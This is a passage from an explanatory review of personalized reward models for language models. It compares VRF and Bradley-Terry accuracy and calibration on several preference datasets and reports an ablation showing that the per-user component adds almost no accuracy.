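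VRF improved the predicted probabilities more clearly. On PRISM, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.7 for VRF. Average loss was 0.686 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.635 for VRF. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693, so the Bradley-Terry model barely beat that baseline even though it was right 60% of the time, because it was often confidently wrong. But rescaling a single-score model's confidence might achieve some of the same improvement without any information about users.

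Results are again better on simulated users. In the PersonalLLM dataset, each user's preferences are a weighted combination of ten existing reward models. Lee and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for VRF and 90.4% for the single-score Bradley-Terry model in the dataset's most diverse setting. The Bradley-Terry model does well here because each comparison pairs the user's highest-scoring response out of eight with their lowest-scoring one, and most of the ten reward models probably agree on such pairs. UltraFeedback-P contains only pairs on which users disagree, so the accuracy of a single-score model on simulated users depends mainly on how researchers choose the pairs.

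### Removing the personal part

A model may beat a Bradley-Terry model by learning better scores for everyone, without learning about individuals. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues tested for this with a low-rank model that splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They set the personal part to zero after training to measure how much it contributes.

They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. From Community Alignment, they took 200 users who wrote in English and had a median of 225 comparisons each, many more than in the other tests. The reward model they started from was right 64.0% of the time. Their model reached 67.0%, while the corrected version of LoRe fell to 60.8% because it had memorised its training data.

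Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the whole gain came from the shared part. The result was the same for users with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared part alone. On both datasets, scores fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than scores fitted to another user.

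To check that the method could find individual preferences, the researchers created 60 artificial users with known tastes. Scores fitted to each user predicted 91% of that user's choices, compared with 52% for a single set of scores shared by everyone. They also planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, where personal scores predicted 88% of choices and shared scores predicted 57%.

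These checks rule out a complete failure of the method, but the planted preferences were strong and easy to express as a weighted sum of the language model's features. Real differences could be weaker or take another form. The features also came from a reward model trained to give each response a single score for everyone, which may have discarded information about how people's preferences differ. VRF also updates the language model, which could be one reason it showed a small gain on PRISM.

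The small experiment on repeated judgments implies that even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 80% of their choices, because people are inconsistent. If Community Alignment users are similarly consistent, the 67% that Eldagla and colleagues reached is about 13 points below this limit. Better shared scores could close some of this gap, and individual tastes may account for the rest.
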